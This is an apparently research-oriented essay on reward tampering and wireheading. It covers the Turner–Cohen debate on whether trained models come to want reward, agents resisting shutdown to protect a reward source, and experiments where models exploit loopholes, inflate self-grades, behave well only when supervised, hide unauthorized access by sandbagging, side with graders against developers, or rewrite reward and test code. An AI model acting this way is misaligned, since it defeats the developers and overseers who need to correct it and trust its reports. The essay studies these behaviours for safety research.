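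The formula used to reward information matters even without noise. Viteri and colleagues give an example with four hidden yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. An agent that scores itself by the total change in its probabilities prefers the second action. Revealing everything at once changes the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds by a total of 1.875, while revealing three facts separately changes them by 1 each time, for a total of 3. Information gain gives the sensible ranking, with 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second, because splitting a discovery into stages does not change its total in bits.

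These results describe agents that maximize their objectives perfectly. A trained system might not find the best policy, and might pick up useful information on the way.

### The dark room

A designer might try to keep an agent away from noise by having it minimize surprise instead, but the agent would then do best to find a dark, silent room where nothing changes and stay there. Minimizing surprise would lead the agent to predict its surroundings and avoid accidents and breakdowns, but it would also give the familiar blank wall the highest possible score, as reversing the signs in the Shannon column of the table shows.

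This is the dark-room problem, which critics usually raise against theories that the brain works to minimize surprise, since people and animals do leave dark rooms. Defenders of these theories reply that surprise depends on what an animal expects. One that expects to be fed and warm will find a dark room more and more surprising as it gets hungry. The designers of a machine would have to build in expectations meant to be satisfied only by useful behavior, but an agent with a delusion box could satisfy them with false observations. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent creates the equivalent of a dark room by giving itself an endless string of zeros.

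*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* notes an apparent conflict between seeking varied observations and seeking observations that the agent's model predicts well. In principle, an agent that seeks information gain avoids both extremes. Once it understands a dark room or a random screen, it can learn nothing more from either, so it has no reason to stay.

### Would the agent guard its television?

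An agent that only stared at a screen would be useless but fairly harmless. A capable one might also defend the screen, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's reward maximizer defends its camera. Hibbard gives some support for this. He says that knowledge-seeking agents are susceptible to the same unintended actions as other utility-maximizing agents, which in his account include misleading people, controlling them and learning their secrets. He does not discuss guarding a source of noise, so extending his claim to that case is an inference.

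If people switch off the Shannon agent, it gets no more surprising observations, so it has the same incentive as a reward maximizer to remove their power to interfere.

The inference needs fewer assumptions about the agent's beliefs than the original argument did. A reward maximizer has to discover that its reward follows the camera and not the state of the world. The Shannon agent calculates its utility from its own predictions, so it has no such ambiguity to resolve. It still has to plan rationally over a long horizon, know that people could switch it off, and be able to gain lasting control against their opposition. The last condition is again the least certain. The agent would also have less to guard than the name "noisy TV" suggests, because randomness is easy to find. Without a television, it might use a coin or the grain in a dim camera picture. It would mainly need to protect its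 sensors, power supply and program.

The Shannon agent could be worse than a reward maximizer in one respect. Reward usually has a maximum, so an agent that has already secured control of its reward gains very little from more resources. The Shannon agent's utility is measured in bits of information. A screen with 1,000 independent random black-and-white pixels yields 1,000 bits per look, and one with 2,000 pixels yields 2,000. If the agent could keep adding sensors, doubling its equipment would double its utility, and it would have a substantial reason to take even the last farmland. This does not apply to the idealized agents that Aslanides and colleagues define, because their set of possible observations is fixed, which limits the bits per look.

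The Square agent might instead try to get itself switched off. Its utility is never above 0, so if death counts as 0 forever, as in Martin and colleagues' analysis, even the best noise source is slightly worse than being switched off. Adding 1 to its utility would reverse this preference.

An agent that maximizes information gain can still be unsafe, even though it has no reason to guard a television it understands. It can't learn anything after a shutdown, so it has a reason to resist one while there is still something to find out. Ring and Orseau expect their knowledge seeker to become somewhat more timid when the environment can alter its code. An information-seeking agent might also have a reason to run any experiment whose result it can't predict, including experiments on people. It soon runs out of things to learn in a small grid, but that would take much longer in the real world.

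An agent driven only by curiosity also wouldn't do any particular job for its designers, so they would probably have to combine curiosity with a reward. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent called BayesExp, which normally maximizes reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. It never permanently stops exploring, so it should eventually leave the corner where the simplified AIXI stayed to avoid possible traps. Its continued exploration would also make it more likely to put a piece of paper in front of the camera and find out what happens to its reward.

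## Do systems trained on reward come to want it?

AIXI and the agent in front of the magic box both choose actions for the reward they expect. Most AI systems that companies build are neural networks, and reinforcement learning adjusts a network after each batch of attempts so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Nothing in that procedure specifies the score as the network's goal. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that such systems do not end up optimizing reward. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restated part of the argument more simply. If Turner and Ringer are right, ordinary training does not produce the kind of agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne correctly described.

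A system can collect a lot of reward without wanting it. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the cleaning robot were a reward optimizer, it would prefer a dirty office and a score of 1 to a clean office and a score of 0. As long as the score tracks the dirt correctly, this choice never comes up in training, so a robot that cares about clean floors and one that cares about its score behave the same way.

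### What a reward does to a network

Ringer sets out the usual order of events. The network acts through a number of episodes, and a separate program scores them. The training program then changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that actions from good episodes become more likely. In the simplest version, the change after an action a in a situation s is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

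Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters θ to make the action more likely. The reward R, together with a small step size α, only sets how far to move. The network does not receive R as an input.

Suppose a simple robot has one adjustable number, which sets its probability p of tampering instead of cleaning. Tampering earns 1 and cleaning earns 0.8. Averaged over both actions, an update moves the number toward tampering by

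α · p(1 − p) · 0.2

On average, an update moves a robot that tampers half the time by 0.05α, and moves one that tampers once in a million episodes 250,000 times less. Even that small average comes from the rare episodes in which the robot tampers. In 1,000 episodes, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering at all, and until it does, every update strengthens cleaning.

Turner's core objection is that training cannot reinforce tampering in an agent that never tries it. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward. Turner remarks that, by the same reasoning, a person's brain would force them to cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. But the theorems apply only to a learner that tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

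The mechanism doesn't rule out tampering, though, because a large network uses the same parameters in many situations. Training that rewards a robot for fooling the camera in small ways may also make the robot more likely to edit the scoring program, which it has never touched.

Ringer compares training to breeding dogs. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do, and eventually has dogs that sit on command, although no dog ever gets a biscuit. Ringer concludes that a trained model's goal will obviously not be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. This goes too far, since a game-playing agent may see the score on the screen, and a coding model may find the file that contains the tests. Ringer also accepts that training would favor a model with an internal goal closely correlated with the score. A reader disputes this in a comment on the essay, arguing that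 training changes a model in small steps and could not reach such a model if all the similar models scored badly.

### Why a clever agent might leave the button alone

Turner's argument applies even to an agent that understands how it is rewarded. For example, a person might press a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, with each press triggering an update like the one above. By the time the robot works out what the button does, training has built up its habits of noticing trash and putting it away, so it judges plans by how much trash they remove. It predicts that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button and neglect trash, so it leaves the button alone.

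Cohen's agent and Turner's robot could therefore respond differently to learning that reward follows the camera. Cohen's agent would change its plans, while Turner's robot would learn something about how its training works without gaining a new goal.

A robot that wanted tidy rooms rather than reward would not necessarily be safe. Quintin Pope points out that the robot would probably want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its goals. It would be seeking power to protect its preference for tidy rooms, and people would still have lost control of the button.

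Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and secure its reward, but doesn't think AIXI is a good guide to trained systems. His objection mainly concerns training methods that adjust a policy directly. It may apply less well to a system that chooses its actions largely by searching through possible plans, especially if it ranks them by predicted reward. Turner and Cohen thus disagree much more about which agents training will produce than about what a reward maximizer would do.

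### An agent that has to find out its goal

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers these objections by returning to the agent that must work out its goal in each unfamiliar video game. The agent needs an observation, such as the score on the screen, to tell whether it is succeeding. Cohen says it doesn't matter whether anyone calls this observation "reward". The agent treats it as evidence about its goal and receives it through physical equipment, so the agent can interfere with it.

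Cohen applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that learns what to do from its user's remarks. If the only explanation of success it considers is hearing "perfect, that's great", it will try to hear those words, and it may discover that it can do so by interfering with the microphone.

This is a good answer to Ringer's point that models never see the reward, because an agent that must learn new goals on the job has to see something that plays the same role. It is a weaker answer to Turner, because an agent that must pay attention to feedback may not aim at the feedback itself. A cook can learn from a diner's face whether the soup needs salt without caring about the diner's expression for its own sake. A chatbot could likewise use praise as evidence that it has helped, and still aim to help. It could be fooled by false praise, like the house robot in the shower, but it would have no reason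 to manufacture that praise.

### "It just wants to win at chess"

Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Cohen would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning at chess, while someone else would say that it just wants to win. The two descriptions predict the same moves. Cohen prefers to talk about belief because it makes clear that the program needs "an enormous inductive bias", meaning a very strong initial preference for the distal model.

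The two descriptions imply different behavior when the evidence changes. Suppose an agent starts out a million to one in favor of the distal model. It then holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera three times, and each time it gets the reward written on the paper. If it puts the chance of an equipment fault producing each result at 1 in 1,000, the three tests leave it a thousand to one in favor of the proximal model. An agent that merely has a strong bias will therefore change its goal if it ever sees the results, although the bias may keep it from running the tests.

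Turner's robot would see the same three results and keep collecting trash. In Cohen's terms, it would be completely certain of the distal model, so no evidence could change its mind. Such certainty sounds extraordinarily hard to design, but on Turner's account it takes no special effort, because training gave the robot a habit of pursuing trash without leading it to ask where reward comes from. Cohen's description is accurate for agents that revise their goals in light of reward, but whether trained networks do this is the point in dispute.

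### Could a system excel at getting reward without trying?

Cohen's simplest reply is that an agent that gets far more reward than any person could is probably trying to get it. He says it would take "pretty tremendous evidence" to convince him otherwise. He makes an exception for narrowly trained systems, such as chess programs.

The reply is a persuasive argument that advanced systems will be trying to achieve something. A system that runs a company or conducts original research will face situations that its training did not cover, and stored habits would not be enough. But it could be trying to do the task rather than to get reward. Turner points out that when doing the task and getting reward always go together, training selects equally for systems that pursue either one. Similarly, if the goal in a game is also the only red object, training selects equally for agents that pursue the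 goal and agents that pursue red things.

Performance therefore distinguishes the motives only where the grading departs from the task, and an agent that tracks the grading will do better there. Suppose the grader agrees with the designers in 99% of episodes, and a network starts with two competing motives. Doing what the designers want earns an average reward of 0.99, and pleasing the grader earns 1. In a simple model of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of the grader-pleasing motive by e^0.01. If those odds start at one to a million, they become even after about 1,400 rounds, or about 14,000 if the grader is right 99.9% of the time.

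So a small flaw in the grading could eventually favor an agent that tries to please the grader, as Cohen expects. But he needs two substantial assumptions. The motive must exist in some form at the start, since the calculation only multiplies what is already there, and the agent must be able to tell which episodes the grader will misjudge.

### People don't pursue genetic fitness

Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Most people have never thought about this quantity, let alone tried to maximize it. They want food, sex, friends and children, and many use contraception. Turner takes this as a counterexample to the idea that selecting agents for some quantity must produce agents that pursue it.

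Cohen's first answer in the Hear This Idea interview is that evolution is slow, crude and unfinished. People are fairly good at spreading their genes but not amazing at it, and after many more generations, more people would probably aim at it explicitly. He expects future training algorithms to discard less successful policies much faster. But he accepts that a poor selection process with long gaps between updates could fail to produce a maximizer.

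His second answer is that evolution can act only on lives that people actually live. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have shaped how men respond to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, find the behavior that would do best there, and adjust the policy before any sperm bank existed.

This answer also weakens the objection about exploration. A training program could simulate the cleaning robot editing its score, predict a reward of 1, and reinforce the edit, even if no robot had ever made one. But the program would need a world model detailed enough to include the scoring computer, and it would have to count the simulated reward as a success. The designers could leave such scenarios out or score them as failures. Developers of language models also mostly score attempts the model has actually made, so Cohen's second answer describes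 a possible future method better than it describes much current training.

A person's brain may be a closer comparison than evolution, because it learns from rewards within a single lifetime. Most people don't organize their lives around stimulating their reward circuits, and they may avoid addictive drugs because they can foresee how the drugs would change them. But some people become addicts, and Turner suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The comparison suggests that reward could become one motive among several, but it doesn't show how strong that motive would be in a machine.

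### Language models already know about reward

In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that a system would think about reward early enough in training for the thought to be reinforced. Ajeya Cotra thought training would likely lead models to "play the training game", but she wrote on the blog Cold Takes that models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to do so. Turner used to ask why an early agent would think "putting trash away will lead to reward" any more than "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue".

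Language models learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, including descriptions of rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner now accepts that these models can have thoughts about reward from the start, so training could reinforce those thoughts. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

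Training may also favor such thoughts because asking what the grader wants can help with both solving a maze and writing a sonnet, while a habit that only helps with mazes earns nothing on the sonnet. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect more reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy. They add that it would be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same high reward as one that shares the developers' aims.

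*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the opposite can happen. A model might see training as a way to become better at helping people. If this purpose shapes its answers and the answers score well, the essay argues, the update will strengthen the purpose along with the answers, which it calls "motive reinforcement". The fear of reward-seeking relies on the same mechanism, so the outcome depends on which motives are active when a model produces its best answers, and on how much better the answers from one motive score than those from another.

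Few researchers have measured whether systems trained on reward come to want it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion.

The risk also depends on exactly what the model would want. Cohen's agent wants reward for as long as possible and needs lasting control of the world to secure it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers a model that only wants a grader to give its answer a high score. Developers could easily satisfy that wish, without even updating the model. A model that cared only about its grade in the current conversation would resemble an agent with a very short horizon, which has little reason to seek lasting control.

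### Does a model follow its grader or its developers?

Some of the best evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions saved during that training, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and ability. In one test, the model wrote that it had to decide what to tell a safety board "to maximize final reward", and that it cared only about the grade for that conversation.

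Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in one environment metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for the program it assumed was grading it. It had evidently learned to think about graders, but successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over this period.

Later training reduced metagaming unevenly. On an impossible coding task, the share of answers with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of this stage and the released model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing down the old ones.

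A model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to its motive. A model that writes "to get a high reward, I should do X" may want reward, or may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) separates some of the possibilities in a test where a user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second model reads the reasoning and records separately whether the first model mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, and suspects a trick.

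Højmark and colleagues use a more direct method, which is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and office memos, and train two copies of the model on them. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the alternative. The other learns the reverse. For a style f, the result is

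gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

If a model used the style 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap would be 70 percentage points in favor of the grader. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict because when the researchers described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in its instructions may recognize a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

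The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model served. They then applied it to o3. In one environment, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can complete its task only by breaking that promise.

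| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference in the documents, so the late version sided with the grader against its developers. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while the balance between other parties changed little. The strength of the trend varied by test.

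This is strong evidence against the view that reward only shapes a model from outside and never becomes something the model takes into account. In Cohen's terms, the late version acts on a fairly proximal model, in which success depends on the grader's judgment and not on what the developers wanted. But the grader's judgment is only one step in the reward process. In this test, the model had no opportunity to raise its score while displeasing the grader, so the test doesn't show that it would tamper with the score.

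For that reason, it doesn't meet Turner's standard for a counterexample either. Under that standard, ordinary training must have led the system to choose getting a higher reward signal without doing the task over doing the task without getting the signal, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system must also influence the signal itself, and nobody can have told it to maximize reward.

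Højmark and colleagues also do not establish why the model sides with the grader. It may value approval for its own sake or as a way to protect something else, such as its present goals. The two motives look the same while a grader is present, but if the grader lost its power over the model, only the first would still give the model a reason to please anyone.

Their review of other companies' models contains similar signs. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and wrote their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. The representation was therefore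 helping the model score well, though possibly by helping it work out what the task required.

Some models have also acted on the grading process itself. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We can't tell from either case whether the model valued the grade or had just found a shortcut. A model that wanted a good grade might hold back because it expected to lose the grade if anyone noticed, but so might a model with some other reason to hide.

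### Models that think about their next update

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about more than its current grade. It considered that developers might train on its output, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes its reasoning was about what sort of agent it wanted to be in future. The researchers call this "update-aware reasoning". The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to prompt such thoughts.

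GLM-5.3's reasoning resembles that of Turner's robot more than that of Cohen's agent. The robot avoids the button because of how the resulting update would change its goals, and GLM-5.3 likewise treats reward as something that will change it. But Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during training. If so, a model could start by studying its grader to score well and later use the same knowledge to influence how training changes it. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, but a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way.

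OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026) describes the same pattern during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the risk and went ahead anyway. It occasionally asked the developers to exclude its output from training or to give it a negative reward. An agent that valued reward above everything else would not sincerely make such a request, but it might make one insincerely if it expected to impress the grader. The requests alone therefore don't show whether the model valued reward above everything else.

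Actions can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but thinks another will be marked correct. It reasons that giving the second answer would keep training from eroding its honesty. It then appears to dismiss this idea, but gives the second answer anyway.

A model that wanted reward would give the expected answer, but so would a model that was protecting its honesty. The model's reasoning would be only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the model seemed to reject that reasoning before it acted. If the episode were run again with a grader that accepted either answer, and the model gave the answer it believed, that would show that the grading had influenced its original choice, but not whether it cared about the grade for its own sake.

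## Experiments in which agents could tamper

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork about motives by comparing an agent that can tamper with one that can't. They have done so since at least 2017, first with small neural networks that moved around grids and later with language models that could grade themselves or interfere with the tests of their code. The agents often tampered. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had in mind agents that work out where reward comes from and plan to control it. Tampering alone doesn't show such planning, because an agent trained by trial and error may just repeat whatever scored well.

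### A bucket over the agent's head

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments that give the agent a reward and also keep a hidden score of how well it does what the designers wanted. In one environment, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent earns reward for each plant that looks watered. One square contains a bucket, which acts as a simple delusion box. An agent on that square has the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, so it gets the maximum reward while the real plants dry out.

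Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes. The researchers had expected this because neither program has any way to take the hidden score into account. They also acknowledge that the agent had no way to tell that the bucket was any worse than a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once.

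The bucket was also easy to find. The grid had at most 100 squares, and the programs made many random moves early in training, so they would eventually reach the bucket and collect the reward. The experiment confirms that trial-and-error learners keep using a delusion box once they have found one by chance, much as Olds's rats kept pressing the pedal.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the same environments into text. A language model receives the grid drawn in characters and chooses a move, but its instructions don't mention the goal or how it earns reward. They tested four models on the tomato task without training them on it.

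| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gap between the columns suggests that three of the models spent time under the bucket. But even GPT-5-mini collected only about a quarter of the available reward, and a model that knows nothing about the reward might walk onto an unusual square out of curiosity or by mistake. In another environment, which tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score because it mistook the square that switches it off for an item to collect.

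Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on environments that did not include the tomato task. Two of these environments have a loophole in the reward, but neither loophole involves changing the reward process, so these results concern gaming the reward rather than tampering with it.

One loophole is a shortcut across a square where the agent loses 30 points of observed reward, but only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score includes the deduction either way. Since the supervisor is absent in half the episodes, an agent that takes the shortcut whenever it is alone will have a hidden score 15 points below its observed reward on average. The models had no such gap before training. Afterward, two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion,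 the figures were about 40 and 25.

The gap is 15 points at both sizes, so both models apparently took the shortcut nearly every time they were unsupervised. The larger model also scored about 15 points higher on both measures, roughly what an agent would gain by taking the longer route whenever the supervisor was watching. It seems to have learned to behave well only under supervision, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop those expensive runs before training had fully settled.

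In the other loophole, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a racetrack and can earn them by moving back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters both learned to do this. Their observed reward was about 22, while their hidden score stayed near 0 out of a maximum of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes:

- A training method that gives credit for individual steps made no difference.
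- Instructions to explore delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
- A record of the last 10 steps instead of 2 did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

They blame a failure to explore: the models were competent enough to find a decent strategy immediately, so they never discovered the safe one.

That is probably true of what happened in training, but discovering the safe strategy would not have been enough. *Satisfied, Not Solving* points out that the shortcut also earns more of the reward that training optimizes. Leike and colleagues say that the boat's loop earns the same reward as driving around the track. Better exploration can help only where the intended behavior earns more reward, so a learner that explored every possibility would still have a reason to take the shortcut and no reason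 to prefer driving laps.

### Models that grade their own work

A language model whose reward is the grade it gives itself can tamper by writing a higher number. Africa and Ting studied this case as an instance of their dominance lemma, which proves that an agent does best to tamper if it always has an action that yields the full reward of 1 and honest work earns less. Here that action is giving itself a grade of 1. If honest work earns at most 0.2 on average, tampering earns at least 0.8 more.

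Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions. In the first, the model answered and an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its answer, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference in results comes from giving the model control of its reward.

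When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward climbed to nearly 1, but its accuracy was about 0.05. Under outside grading, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Accuracy here measures word overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 is not as bad as it sounds, but a fall to 0.05 is still large.

Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so about 60% of the inflation occurred without any incentive. If accuracy was about 0.20 when the grade had no effect, as it was under outside grading, then controlling the reward added the remaining 0.37 by raising the average grade by about 0.22 and lowering accuracy by about 0.15.

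Accuracy may have fallen because quality drifted, rather than because the model traded good summaries for high grades. Once the grade was the reward, training reinforced whatever the model had written before a high grade, whether the summary was good or bad. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. This is compatible with the lemma, which implies that a grade of 1 earns more reward than an honest grade but gives a self-grading model no reason to answer badly.

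Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. When the grade had no effect, inflation was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive. A simpler possibility is that the models already tended to give their summaries high marks, so training had less to change.

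Taking the grade out of the reward removes the incentive to inflate it but may leave some overconfidence. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model could still inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for example if it expected people to use them to decide whether to deploy it.

### A button that resets every need

The lemma covers an agent that can collect full reward at every step forever, whereas *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests agents that can collect only a small, fixed amount by tampering. Its author, Chase Metoyer, trained agents with PPO to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. An agent that solved the task quickly earned a reward of nearly 1.

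The agents also had three needs, to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew over time and fell when the agent took the matching action. The agent's drive D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent gained reward equal to the fall in D, and it lost reward if D rose.

These payments have a strict limit. Over an episode of T steps, they add up to

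(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. The final drive can't be negative, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does. Discounting doesn't raise the limit, since it shrinks each plus term slightly more than the matching minus term.

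Some of the agents had a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the full 0.75. The agent then loses reward as the needs grow again, and another press recovers only what the agent has just lost. The button is therefore worth pressing once or twice, but an agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid after the experiments. With the button, the best solutions always earned at least 1.46, even with discounting, so abandoning the task was never optimal.

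The agents with the button nevertheless abandoned the task, solving it in 2 of 80 runs. Agents without the button solved it in 71 of 80 runs from the same random starting points. In a second task, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. In one setting, agents that received only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, and then adding the button lowered it to 1 of 20.

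Metoyer then penalized the agents for each press. The last column below compares these penalties with the behavior of an agent that chooses among its seven actions at random. Such an agent would press about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps.

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Cost of 91 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.91 |
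| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 9.1 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 91 |

Metoyer had predicted that a charge of 0.1 would not be enough and that only 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. The last column suggests why 0.1 was enough. At 0.01, the charges for random pressing add up to about as much reward as the needs can provide, so the agent loses little by continuing. At 0.1, they add up to about twelve times as much, so the agent has a strong reason to stop pressing even before it has learned anything about the door.

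### Wireheading, or a failure to learn?

Metoyer describes the result as wireheading, and there is a good case for this. The agents with the button met their needs almost fully but left the task undone. When Metoyer replayed them after training, they collected 93% to 96% of the limit from their needs. In three of the four settings, they pressed the button far more often than agents for which the same action did nothing.

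But an agent that prefers tampering should press the button habitually, and these agents had hardly any clear habits. Entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the typical run, and the maximum, for an agent that picks among seven actions at random, is 1.95. A random agent would press the button on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on only 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and pressed it more often than a random agent, on 19% and 27% of steps, only when needs grew faster.

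Nearly all the agents reached the goal by accident early in training, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to reach it reliably, so the agents generally weren't giving up a skill they had acquired.

Metoyer tentatively suggests that an agent pressing at random already keeps its needs low, so it collects nearly all the reward tied to those needs without learning anything. Frequent small rewards from the button would then outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nobody has tested this explanation. Every run also used the same setting for how strongly PPO encourages random behavior, and a different setting could change the results a great deal.

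If "wireheading" implies that the agents came to prefer the button, "failure to learn" therefore describes them better. The button still caused the failure, since agents without it learned the task from the same starting points, and the outcome is equally bad for a designer. Even a proof that tampering isn't worthwhile doesn't guarantee that training will produce an agent that does the job. In a simplified version of the grid, the button was worth only 0.01 to 0.05 to an optimal agent, yet adding it to the full task made nearly every run fail.

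### From small cheats to the reward function

In all these experiments, the agents could practice on the loophole itself. Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether language models that had practiced on easier loopholes would go on to tamper. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a task in which they could edit the program that calculated their reward. Some of the models rewrote it, although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in less than 1% of attempts. Neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

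Even a rate below 1% is relevant to Turner's objection that training can't reinforce tampering in an agent that never tries it. If a model edited its reward once in 1,000 attempts at a task, a training run of 100,000 attempts would contain about 100 edits, each followed by a high reward. Denison and colleagues' result suggests that practice at lesser cheating could lead a model to start tampering.

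Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of behavior that might lead people to lose control of AI. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered all of that behavior, and whether its results were likely to hold elsewhere. Denison and colleagues' study received the middle grade, "proceed with caution", on all three counts. That made its evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The main reservation was that developers might never train a model on such a series of tasks. The review considered only studies available by August 2025, so it does not grade later experiments.

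Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, partly addressed this reservation by using coding tasks from the company's own training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data, and then rewarded it for passing tests. One way was to stop a program before the tests ran. Another was to add a file that made the testing software report success, which counts as tampering because it changes the reward process.

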